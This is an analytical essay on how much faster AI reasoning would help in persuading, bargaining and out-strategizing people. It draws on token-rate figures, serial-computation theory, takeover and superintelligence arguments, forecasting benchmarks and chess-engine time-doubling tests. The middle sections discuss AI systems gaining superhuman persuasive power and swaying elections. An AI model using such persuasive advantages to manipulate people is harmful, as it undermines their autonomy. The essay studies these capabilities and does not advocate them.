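# How much faster thinking helps in persuading and out-strategizing people

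## What thinking faster means and how its benefit is measured

AI systems differ from people in both how fast and how well they reason. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, many times faster than a person can talk. How much that speed helps in changing someone's mind, striking a deal or out-planning an opponent is a separate question, and it is confusing because "thinking faster" can mean several things.

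A person arguing by text with an AI system about whether to sign a petition might type a fifty-word reply. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, timed 168,000 volunteers copying out English sentences and found an average speed of about 52 words per minute. At that speed the reply takes about a minute, or longer if the person has to think what to write. A model that produces 75 tokens per second could write 4,500 tokens in that minute. At 20 words to every 50 tokens, a rough conversion from the discussion under the essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, this is 1,800 words, or twelve minutes of speech at 150 words per minute. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports up to 750 tokens per second for a leading model on special hardware. At that rate, the model could write two hours of speech in the same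 minute.

The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests that while the user is busy, the system plan for the user's most likely answers, then for what might follow each of them, so that a considered reply is ready when the message arrives. In the petition case, it might prepare for a worry about cost and for distrust of the organisers, draft several replies to each, and discard the ones this person would find pushy. Some of that work is wasted whenever the person writes something unexpected. Extra drafts may also add little, since the third may already be about as good as the thirtieth.

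### Four advantages that share a name

One advantage is more thinking time per response, measured in seconds or in tokens. A model's thinking budget is the number of reasoning tokens it may produce, or does produce, before it answers. Developers usually let customers adjust it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 has five reasoning levels, which change how much the model thinks, and a separate fast mode, which does the same thinking at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed.

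Lower latency, a shorter delay between receiving a message and sending the reply, can be an advantage even with almost no thinking. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. The robot detects which shape the human hand is forming and makes the winning shape a moment later, so it may win every round without any strategy.

Throughput is how much text or information a speaker delivers per unit of time. High throughput doesn't imply much thought behind the words, and a persuader can easily send more words than the persuadee (the party being persuaded) will take in. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. It also reports that people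 read at 28 to 45 bits per second and understand less above that rate. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations, where much of the talk was filler, and arrived at a lower rate of about 13 bits per second.

The remaining advantage is the amount a system can do in a day. If it finishes each task sooner, or runs many copies of itself, it can hold more conversations, rehearse more of them and read more about each person beforehand. This can add up to a lot of influence even if no single conversation goes better than it would have with a human persuader.

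Thinking time and latency pull against each other. If *T* is the wait before a reply, *c* the fixed delay for transmission and for processing the conversation so far, *n* the number of reasoning tokens and *r* the rate at which the model produces them, then roughly

*T* = *c* + *n*/*r*.

At a fixed *r*, more thought means a longer wait. Raising *r* tenfold allows nearly ten times the thought in the same wait, or the same thought in little more than a tenth of the time. The fixed part of the wait, however, is fixed only for a given conversation length. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured the time to the first token at different conversation lengths, with reasoning switched off. The delay grew with length in all four models, and in the two GPT-5.6 models each added block of text increased the delay by more than the one before.

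The equation also shows how an experiment can confound the effect of thinking with other effects. If a study raises a model's thinking budget and participants wait longer for replies as a result, both the amount of thinking and the delay have changed. If the extra thinking also makes the messages longer, message length has changed too.

### Serial and parallel thinking

Serial thinking speed is the number of reasoning steps, each building on the last, that a mind completes per unit of time. Parallel thinking runs many lines of thought at once and then combines them, which adds reasoning steps without making any single line deeper. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Helpers speed up an easy puzzle because they can fill in many of the blanks independently, but they mostly wait in a hard one, where each blank depends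 on others.

Their cleaner example is Rule 110, in which a row of cells, each on or off, produces a new row at every step. Eight short rules determine each new cell from the three nearest cells in the row above. Suppose we want to know whether a certain cell in row 1,000 will be on. A thousand processors can divide the cells of each row among themselves, but they can't compute a cell in row 500 until the cells above it in row 499 exist, and no general shortcut to row 1,000 is known.

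Formally, a problem of input size *N* is parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a width that grows no faster than some power of *N* and a depth that grows no faster than some power of log *N*. Every other problem is inherently serial. Researchers widely assume, but have not proved, that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time are serial in this sense.

The distinction matters for language models because a single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token becomes input for the next pass, so the sequence grows longer. A thinking budget is therefore partly a limit on the number of sequential steps. Parallel copies cannot replace those steps when the work must be done in order. By Amdahl's law, which Liu and colleagues cite, if a tenth of a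 job must run in sequence, no number of copies can speed up the whole job more than tenfold.

Some of the work in persuasion and strategy can be done in parallel, such as drafting twenty opening lines, and some is sequential, such as tracing where a bluff leads after five rounds of reply and counter-reply. Liu and colleagues prove that some problems of deciding step by step require serial computation for good decisions. They also concede that their results concern the general case, that most instances met in practice may have parallel solutions, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. The last concession seems to matter most for persuasion, because an argument can work without being the best possible one.

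[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The last concession weighs most for persuasion, where nobody needs the best possible argument, only one that works."]

In experiments with language models, serial thinking does better than many separate attempts on some tasks but not on others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a small model, Gemma3 12B, on long tasks in which each step depends on the last. Letting the model reason step by step helped a great deal, while a majority vote over many quick answers, using the same total number of tokens, helped only slightly. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that, in several open models, refining earlier attempts worked better than making independent ones with the same amount of computation. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight quick attempts with one reasoned attempt on programming tests. The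 reasoned attempt was 1.3 points more accurate on one benchmark, the eight quick ones were 1.3 points more accurate on another, and the two were within 0.2 points of each other on a third. Picking the best of eight programs is easy because programs are easy to test, but a persuader has no such test for choosing among eight draft messages.

### Machine rates and human rates

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures models under load every six hours, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. In autumn 2026, the ten highest-scoring entries on its *LLM Leaderboard* produced between 56 and 139 tokens per second, and the fastest model overall, Celeris-1, produced 1,581. People speak at 125 to 175 words per minute, according to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026). The table converts 50 tokens to 20 words; the more common rule of thumb, four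 tokens to three words, would nearly double the models' speeds in words.

| | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Person typing | 0.9 |
| Person speaking | 2–3 |
| Ten highest-scoring entries | 22–56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 300 |
| Celeris-1 | about 630 |

People still start responding sooner than models do. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the usual gap between speakers at around 200 milliseconds, although producing speech takes over 600. The gap is this short because people plan their answer while the other person is still talking. In a quiz experiment described in *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023), participants answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the decisive clue came early in the question. The quickest models on the leaderboard take more than 400 milliseconds to begin, and the ten highest-scoring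 entries take from 18 seconds to more than ten minutes, presumably spent mostly on reasoning.

Processor clock rates greatly exaggerate these differences. A graphics chip ticks about a billion times a second and a synapse fires at most about a hundred times, which suggests a ten-millionfold advantage, but no useful step of thought fits into one tick. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates that an efficient matrix multiplication takes about 100 microseconds and that a large model needs some 200 of them in a row for each token, which makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second. Hardware has since exceeded that limit. Er, writing for the chip maker Cerebras, credits the 750 tokens per second to keeping the model's weights on the chip, which avoids fetching them again for every token. Even 750 tokens per second is only about a hundred times the pace of speech,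 so clock rates still greatly overstate the advantage.

Token rates are also misleading, though less so. By Er's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast runs at 11 times the token rate of Claude Fable 5 but finished a 2,500-question examination only about seven times faster, in about 11 hours rather than 78. Tokens from different models are also not equally useful. Claude Haiku 5.5 at its maximum setting produces 235 tokens per second and scores 36 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Claude Opus 5.5 produces 94 and scores 59. Some models do not write in sequence at all. *Fastest AI in 2026* describes Mercury 2 as refining several blocks of text at once, so its token rate does not count serial steps.

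The human side of the comparison is just as unreliable, because it measures speech, and a good deal of thinking never becomes words. Nobody knows how many minutes of thought the twelve minutes of talk in the petition example equal.

### Yardsticks

In games the usual measure is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their results. If one player stands *d* points above another, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

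*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a lead of 200 points this gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. Equal players expect 0.5.

Persuasion studies mostly report a persuasive effect, which is how far people's attitudes shift on a scale from 0 to 100 compared with a control group, in percentage points. If people who talked with the AI average 52 afterwards and a comparable group who didn't talk with it averages 43, the effect is 9 points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so a 9-point effect does not mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides.

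In a negotiation over price, researchers can measure the share of the surplus each side gets. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,000 and a seller would accept $800. The surplus is $200, and at a price of $880 the buyer gets $120 of it, or 60 per cent. This measure leaves out negotiations that end without a deal, so a tough bargainer may win large shares but reach few agreements. The three measures can't be converted into one another, so a gain of 100 Elo points from longer thinking in chess does not correspond to any particular number of attitude points.

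### Two senses of diminishing returns

People often say that thinking longer brings diminishing returns without specifying whether they mean per added second or per doubling of thinking time. The table compares two invented players who both start from one second of thought per move. Player A gains 50 Elo points with every doubling. Player B gains 50 with the first doubling, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before.

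| Seconds per move | A: total gain | A: gain per added second | B: total gain | B: gain per added second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 150 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 200 | 6.3 | 93.8 | 0.8 |

Both players gain less from each added second, but only B also gains less from each doubling, and B can never gain more than 100 points in all. The difference between them is small at first. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in thinking time, A has gained 500 points and would expect to score 0.95 against its one-second self, while B would expect 0.64. The benefit to a machine that may one day think a thousand times faster than its opponent therefore depends heavily on which player it resembles.

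Real curves can be hard to classify. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol rises from 35 to 55 index points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, while the cost per task, a rough stand-in for the amount of thinking, rises from $0.16 to $1.27. The first step up adds about nine points per doubling of cost, and the last adds about four. That looks more like B than A, but with only five settings and rounded scores, we can't tell whether the gains are approaching a ceiling.

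## Theoretical arguments for large gains and for early limits

Some writers expect a much faster mind's advantage to keep growing with speed, as Player A's did. Others think there is soon nothing more worth working out in strategy or persuasion, so a fast machine would end up like Player B. Most of them wrote about intelligence in general or about AI taking over the world, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to thinking time.

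### Speed and serial depth

A very fast mind is usually called a speed superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to the chapter, Bostrom distinguishes it from collective superintelligence, which joins many smaller minds, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people can't do at all. Speed and collective superintelligence roughly correspond to serial and parallel thinking. The guide adds that a fast system should do at least as well as a comparable group, since it can do the parts of a task one after another and loses less time on communication.

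In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the switching speed of transistors with the firing rate of neurons. They calculate that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand switches in a row. At that speed, a minute spent waiting for someone to type a reply would feel like a week. They use the figure to illustrate what physics permits. Present models are much slower, and even the fastest produce words only a few hundred times faster than people speak.

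Yudkowsky's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) suggests that a persuader with a week to think between messages could use it to reason in longer chains. He contrasts human brains with machines that could run error-free algorithms a billion steps deep. A neuron that fires a hundred times a second can take part in only about a hundred successive steps in that time, so a person deciding whether to call a bluff must rely heavily on recognising familiar situations, while a machine could work through the consequences one by one.

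Yet Yudkowsky, who expects machines to outclass people, thinks better algorithms will matter more than speed. He points out that the dominant species on the planet isn't the one with the fastest neurons, and he doesn't think sped-up humans would count as superintelligent. His view therefore gives only modest support to the case for large gains from speed alone.

The argument from depth also requires persuasion and strategy to contain long chains worth following. A persuader who prepares for three plausible replies to each message must prepare 3⁵, or 243, lines of conversation to plan five exchanges ahead, and each further exchange triples the number. A thousand times more thinking therefore extends the plan by only about six exchanges. If people give one of the three prepared replies 80 per cent of the time, the plan still applies after five exchanges about a third of the time, and after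 eleven less than a tenth of the time. Game programs also gain roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their thinking time, even though the rules of a game like chess limit an opponent's replies. If models that reason for longer don't persuade or bargain any better, the likely explanation is that conversations lack the depth this argument requires.

### Small advantages that add up

A small edge may be enough if there are many contests, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Gwern is responding to the claim that AI will stay weak because problems get harder so steeply with size that even a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger ones, and so gains little from its speed. Gwern disputes nearly every step of this argument, including the assumption that slightly better solutions bring only slightly better results.

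Gwern's chess example starts from the best human rating in history, Magnus Carlsen's peak of about 2882, and the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we treat that as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game and ignore draws, its chance of winning the majority of a five-game match is

*p*³(10 − 15*p* + 6*p*²) = 0.998.

Carlsen would win about one game in 17 but only one match in 500. Much smaller advantages also grow over a match, but they need more games. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game wins 59 per cent of five-game matches and 84 per cent of 101-game matches.

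Advantages can also multiply within a single attempt. Gwern describes success in many careers as a leaky pipeline, whose result is the product of several factors. A persuasive message has to reach someone, hold their attention, make sense to them, convince them and get them to act. A persuader who is 10 per cent better at each of these five stages gets about 1.6 times as many people to act (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6). In winner-take-all contests, such as most elections, a tiny margin can also be worth as much as a large one.

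The match calculation assumes that the games are independent and that opponents keep playing without learning. If a campaign has a 55 per cent chance in each of 101 towns, but the same news story decides all of them, its chance of winning most of the towns is still 55 per cent. A chess program can beat the same grandmaster every day, but someone who feels manipulated by three messages may not open the fourth. In the pipeline, more thought can improve the wording but may do little to help the message reach people. The compounding argument would be weaker if an advantage found in single conversations shrank when the same people met the persuader again.

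In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He gave no argument and didn't mention speed. One could defend the forecast by saying that persuasion doesn't take genius, and that patience, wide reading and a willingness to repeat explanations may be enough. A fast machine can easily provide all three. But the forecast is about the order in which abilities arrive, and it would be wrong if AI overtook people in most intellectual work while remaining about as persuasive as a good human advocate.

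### Long plans in a chaotic world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but doubt that superior information processing helps much with long-term strategy. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and expect the AI-run firm to have little or no advantage.

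Their main premise is that events involving many people over long periods are chaotic, at least in a loose sense. Small differences at the start grow until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. In the standard mathematical picture, if an error doubles every *d* days, starts at size *e*₀ and makes the forecast useless at size *e*₁, then the forecast is good for

*d* × log₂(*e*₁/*e*₀)

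days. With *d* = 3, halving the initial error buys three more days, and cutting it to a thousandth buys thirty. If more thought did reduce the initial error, the horizon would grow as Player A's rating did, by a fixed amount per doubling. But much of the error comes from not having measured the starting point precisely, and thinking can't repair that. Barak and Edelman cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions in a "Goldilocks zone", hard enough to reward effort but not so hard that effort is wasted.

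They also point to Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, below doctors at about 1.2. They argue that if leadership mainly rewarded quick processing of information, leaders would come from the top thousandth of the population, about three standard deviations above the average. But chief executives' average scores rise with firm size, so ability does seem to matter somewhat. We also can't learn much from differences among Swedish men about a mind that thinks a hundred or a thousand times faster than any of them.

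A better objection is that a strategist needn't foresee everything. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A system that can't predict what a market will do next year can still act, see what happens and revise its plan within the hour. Unpredictability may even favour such a system, because when plans keep going out of date, whoever can replace them soonest benefits most.

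In Barak and Edelman's argument, however, the human chief executive also has fast AI advisers. They note that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so people can use a plan they could never have produced. The human side is slower only by the time it takes to read the advice and decide, a delay that matters in a contest of minutes but hardly at all in one of years. Their argument could be tested by comparing AI-run organisations with ones where people make the final decisions with equally good AI advice. A lasting lead for the AI-run organisations would be strong evidence against it.

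They discuss persuasion only briefly and admit that they are sceptical. They suggest trying to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, to see how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve. The comparison is a little unfair, because a dog can't follow an argument at all and an adult can. Still, it separates two obstacles that people tend to confuse. The persuader may not know what to say, or the other party may want something so much that nothing anyone could say would help. Extra thinking can only address the first.

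### Irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that speed is irrelevant in most areas, because the work requires neither long sequential calculation at high speed nor fast reactions. They accept that speed is an important human limitation and that it explains why machines beat people so easily at chess. Where work does require speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

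They then argue that some tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error from inherent randomness, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

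For forecasting, we can write the idea down exactly. Suppose an event has probability *p*, given everything that anyone could know beforehand, and a forecaster says *q*. If we score the forecast by the squared difference between *q* and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), the average score, where lower is better, is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Thinking can reduce only the second term. For an event with a 70 per cent probability, the first term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 50 per cent averages 0.25, one who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, and one who gives the correct 70 per cent still averages 0.21.

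Nobody can observe *p* directly, though, so it is hard to tell an irreducible error from one that people haven't yet managed to reduce. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins. Human methods had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy, which looked like the limit of the problem until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. The example shows that a long plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a ceiling. It can't show that election forecasts have the same room for improvement, because voters, unlike proteins, don't obey fixed physical laws.

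The persuasion half of the argument covers only persuading people "against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor object that in the tests they had seen, people had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. In some, people only said whether they believed a claim, and in others they gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. They say such results don't show whether AI could talk someone into something dangerous. The objection is fair, but it leaves a great deal of influence outside the prediction. Most voters and customers lose little by changing their minds, and someone who wanted to sway an election would only need to persuade people in that position.

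Narayanan and Kapoor also leave open how much to allow for minor human limitations, giving limited patience as their example for persuasion. That exception is awkward because patience is one of the main advantages of a machine that can do hours' worth of preparation while someone types a sentence, and then do it again for the next person.

### People as practised persuaders and resisters

Evolution gives another reason to expect early limits. People have spent a very long time persuading each other to share food, choose partners and take sides in quarrels, and have needed to avoid being persuaded into bad choices. If that shaped our minds, human persuaders should already be skilled, which leaves a machine less room to improve than in mathematics, which our ancestors didn't need. Their audiences should also be hard to fool. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010)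 that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others.

Yudkowsky accepts part of the premise, describing human brains as mostly adapted to modelling and outwitting other humans, but he concludes that the benefits of better thinking did not quickly run out. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If the benefits had quickly run out, he argues, more efficient brains would have shrunk to save energy, but they grew. He compares that alternative to hunting deer, where a hunter who can already outwit the average deer gains little from being cleverer still, whereas human opponents become cleverer too.

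An arms race of this sort leaves both sides strong, but it tests them only against each other. Human resistance to persuasion developed against persuaders who got tired, had reputations to lose and knew only what they could remember about their listener. It may work less well against one that doesn't tire and has read everything its listener ever posted. But it may still work well if much of it consists of simple habits, such as ignoring strangers who want something, because clever wording has no effect on someone who doesn't read it.

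### Guessing two-thirds of the average

A simple game shows how thinking too far ahead of other people can lose. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and says 33. Someone who expects everybody to reason that way says 22, the next step is 15, then 10, and so on towards 0. Economists call this level-*k* reasoning, where a player at level *k* assumes that everyone else is at level *k* − 1 and picks

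50 × (2/3)^*k*.

Perfectly rational players who all know each other to be rational pick 0.

In the classic experiment reported in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel found that real players' first guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, and that nobody picked 0. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong described the reasoning more realistically in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004). In their model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of people who have thought through fewer steps, rather than all being exactly one step behind. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits the behaviour in many games.

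If the average is 37, the winning number is 24.7. The table compares a player who assumes everyone else is one step behind with a player who uses the mixture from Camerer, Ho and Chong's model at 1.5 steps.

| Steps of reasoning | Guess, assuming all are one step behind | Distance from 24.7 | Guess, assuming a mixture | Distance from 24.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.3 | 50.0 | 25.3 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.7 | 33.3 | 8.7 |
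| 2 | 22.2 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 | 2.3 |

A player who reasons ten steps from a wrong assumption does barely better than one who hasn't thought at all. With a decent model of the other players, ten steps do about as well as two or three. The remaining error comes from the model, so the player would gain more by learning about the others than by reasoning further about them.

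That knowledge also has to be about the people who are playing. When the *Financial Times* ran the same contest in 1997, its readers' guesses averaged about 19 and the winning number was 13. Someone who had learned from Nagel's experiment to guess 25 would have been far off. Guesses also fall when the same group plays again and sees earlier results, so even a good model of the players goes out of date.

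A machine that thinks quickly can use its extra time to read about its opponents and test different theories of how they think. But this helps only while there is information it hasn't yet used, and it may have very little to go on when facing a stranger who has written two sentences.

### A decision that is partly noise

Suppose a petition campaign chooses between two messages every morning, and the better one brings in 200 more signatures that day. Which is better depends partly on things that nobody can know in the morning, such as a news story that breaks at noon. Let us say that someone who made perfect use of all the available information would choose correctly 65 per cent of the time. A coin toss is right 50 per cent of the time, so thinking can never be worth more than

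200 × (0.65 − 0.50) = 30

signatures a day. An experienced team that already chooses correctly 64 per cent of the time gets 28 of those. A machine that thought a thousand times longer about the same information could add at most two, and a machine that thought a million times longer couldn't add a third. However steadily accuracy improved at first, it would have to level off before 65 per cent, so nobody can go on improving like Player A in a task with a ceiling.

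The conclusion changes if the team is further from the ceiling than it supposes. At 55 per cent, a better thinker could collect up to 20 more signatures a day. Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics can agree on this arithmetic. Their real disagreement is about whether experienced people choose correctly 55 or 64 per cent of the time when 65 is possible.

The campaign could also get around the ceiling without thinking longer about each choice. If it learned which subscribers open their mail in the evening, the best possible accuracy might rise from 65 to 75 per cent. It could also make the choice in more places. Two extra signatures a day come to 730 a year in one town, but 730,000 in a thousand towns. In that case the compounding argument and the irreducible-error argument can both be right, because AI would gain almost nothing per decision but a good deal in total.

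### Forecasting as an early test

Such a ceiling is easiest to look for in forecasting, because events eventually show who was right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score (the squared error from the formula above) of 0.101 on the institute's test, ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

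The human side of that comparison dates from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from it. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that a frozen baseline isn't a live competitor. Good Judgment has a stake in superforecasters' reputation, but the objection is sound. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared bots with people forecasting the same questions at the same time. Ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had beaten the bot team by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots in the newer comparison trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more opinions evidently doesn't help when the extra ones are poor.

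AI matching the best human forecasters is consistent with both camps' views, so what happens afterwards is more informative. If AI levels off where superforecasters did, superforecasters were probably near the ceiling. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives some support to that reading. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. None of the 527 forecasters on the list in August 2026 had beaten that price by more than luck could explain, and 442 had done worse.

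There are hints in the other direction. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Profits on that scale would mean that market prices leave plenty of room for better thinking. But when many people bet, a few are likely to win spectacularly by chance, and winners are more likely than losers to talk about their results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) found AI agents in five of the top ten places of an open forecasting tournament in August 2026, a year after he had judged that models couldn't compete with the best people. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public, so anyone can check the rankings.

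Even a clear win for AI at forecasting wouldn't settle the question for persuasion, because the person being persuaded can answer back or walk away, while a forecaster's thinking doesn't change the event.

### Where the predictions differ

Both camps expect longer thinking to help in chess, so chess results can't show which camp is right. They disagree about contests where people are unpredictable, have something to lose or can refuse to take part. Narayanan and Kapoor made the early-limits predictions about forecasting and about requests that people would lose something by granting, while Barak and Edelman made the one about long-term strategy. The other rows are inferences from the arguments above.

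| | If gains are large | If limits come early |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect as thinking time doubles | Keeps rising | Levels off after a few doublings |
| Requests that go against the persuadee's interests | AI overtakes trained people | Trained people keep up |
| Bargaining and bluffing against people | Deeper reasoning wins more | Knowing the opponent matters more than depth |
| Strategy over years | AI in charge beats people with AI advisers | Little or no difference |
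| Political forecasting | AI pulls well ahead of the best people | AI stays near their level |
| Repeated contact with the same people | Small edges add up | People adapt or stop listening |

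## Game programs given more time per move

Testers can measure how much extra thinking time helps a chess program by having it play a copy of itself that has twice as much time. The two programs are otherwise identical, so any difference in results must come from the extra time or from luck.

### How a program turns time into strength

A chess program builds a tree of positions from its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some point and estimates which side has the better position. It then works backwards, assuming each player picks their best move. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, searches to a small depth first and then goes deeper step by step until its time is up, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains. To save time, it skips lines that look unpromising or searches them less deeply.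 With unlimited time, it would find the best possible play.

Programs modelled on AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, use a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that at first ranks a pawn-winning move first. The search may then find a dangerous reply, lower its estimate of the move and spend more effort on a safer one.

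Braun also measured how much this revision helps, keeping the network the same and varying only the number of searches per move. Each search follows one line of play to a new position.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

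By the Elo formula, the program without search would score about one point in 10,000 games against the one with 100,000 searches, which take an estimated five seconds or less. Each rating comes from 100 games against a restricted version of Stockfish and could be off by about 50 points either way, so the difference between the last two gains may be noise. The two largest settings also ran several searches at once. Parallel searches start before each other's results are available, so the table may slightly understate how well the program would play if it ran the same number one after another.

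The Go program AlphaGo Zero depended just as heavily on search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, so without search AlphaGo Zero would have been much weaker than its predecessor.

### Matches in which only the clock differs

Hobbyists have run many of the most detailed tests of how thinking time affects chess programs. In October 2021, the computer chess site rebel13.nl published results of matches between copies of the same program that averaged 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds per move. For Komodo Dragon 2.5, then one of the two strongest programs, the four doublings added 55, 47, 44 and 34 Elo points. The total gain of 180 points corresponds to an expected score of 74 per cent for the 16-second copy against the 1-second copy, and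 it scored 74.4 per cent when the two played each other. Stockfish 14 gained 114 points over the same range.

Those gains come from fitting ratings to all the matches at once. The site also reports the gain in each direct match between neighbouring times. These gains are slightly lower for Komodo Dragon and can be compared with those of weaker programs.

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
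|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Fruit, the weakest program in the table, gained almost as much from the last doubling as from the first, as the invented Player A did. The strongest programs gained less even from the first doubling, and their gains shrank faster. The gain from a doubling therefore depends on the player's skill as well as the game.

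In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, a tester known as fastgm reported a longer series of results for an older program, Komodo 9.3. Eight doublings, a 256-fold increase in time, added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points, or 766 in all. Each gain averaged about 86 per cent of the one before, compared with 50 per cent for Player B. If Komodo's gains kept shrinking at that average rate, all further doublings together would add only about 320 points. Even that may be too high, because the gains shrank faster towards the end of the series.

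These are amateur tests, run on home computers and published without error estimates. Stockfish 14's gains fell to 15 and then rose to 24, which is probably noise. Braun's measurements support the general pattern, since they also show large early gains and only about 40 to 60 points per doubling at the top.

### Why each doubling adds less

Part of the decline comes from draws. When Komodo Dragon played with two seconds against one, 76 per cent of the games were drawn, and with 16 seconds against eight, 92 per cent were. The scores and draw rates imply that the copy with more time won about 19 per cent of the games and lost 5 per cent in the faster match, and won about 7 per cent and lost less than 1 per cent in the slower one. The slower match therefore had fewer decisive games, but the copy with more time won a larger share of them. In the thread on Komodo 9.3, Dann Corbit objected that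 Elo gains don't show this kind of improvement, because a program given an hour will choose much better moves than one given a second, even if both draw.

As a search goes deeper, extra time also changes the program's choice of move less often, and it doesn't improve play when the choice stays the same. In the chess program Crafty, the chance of finding a new best move falls exponentially with search depth.

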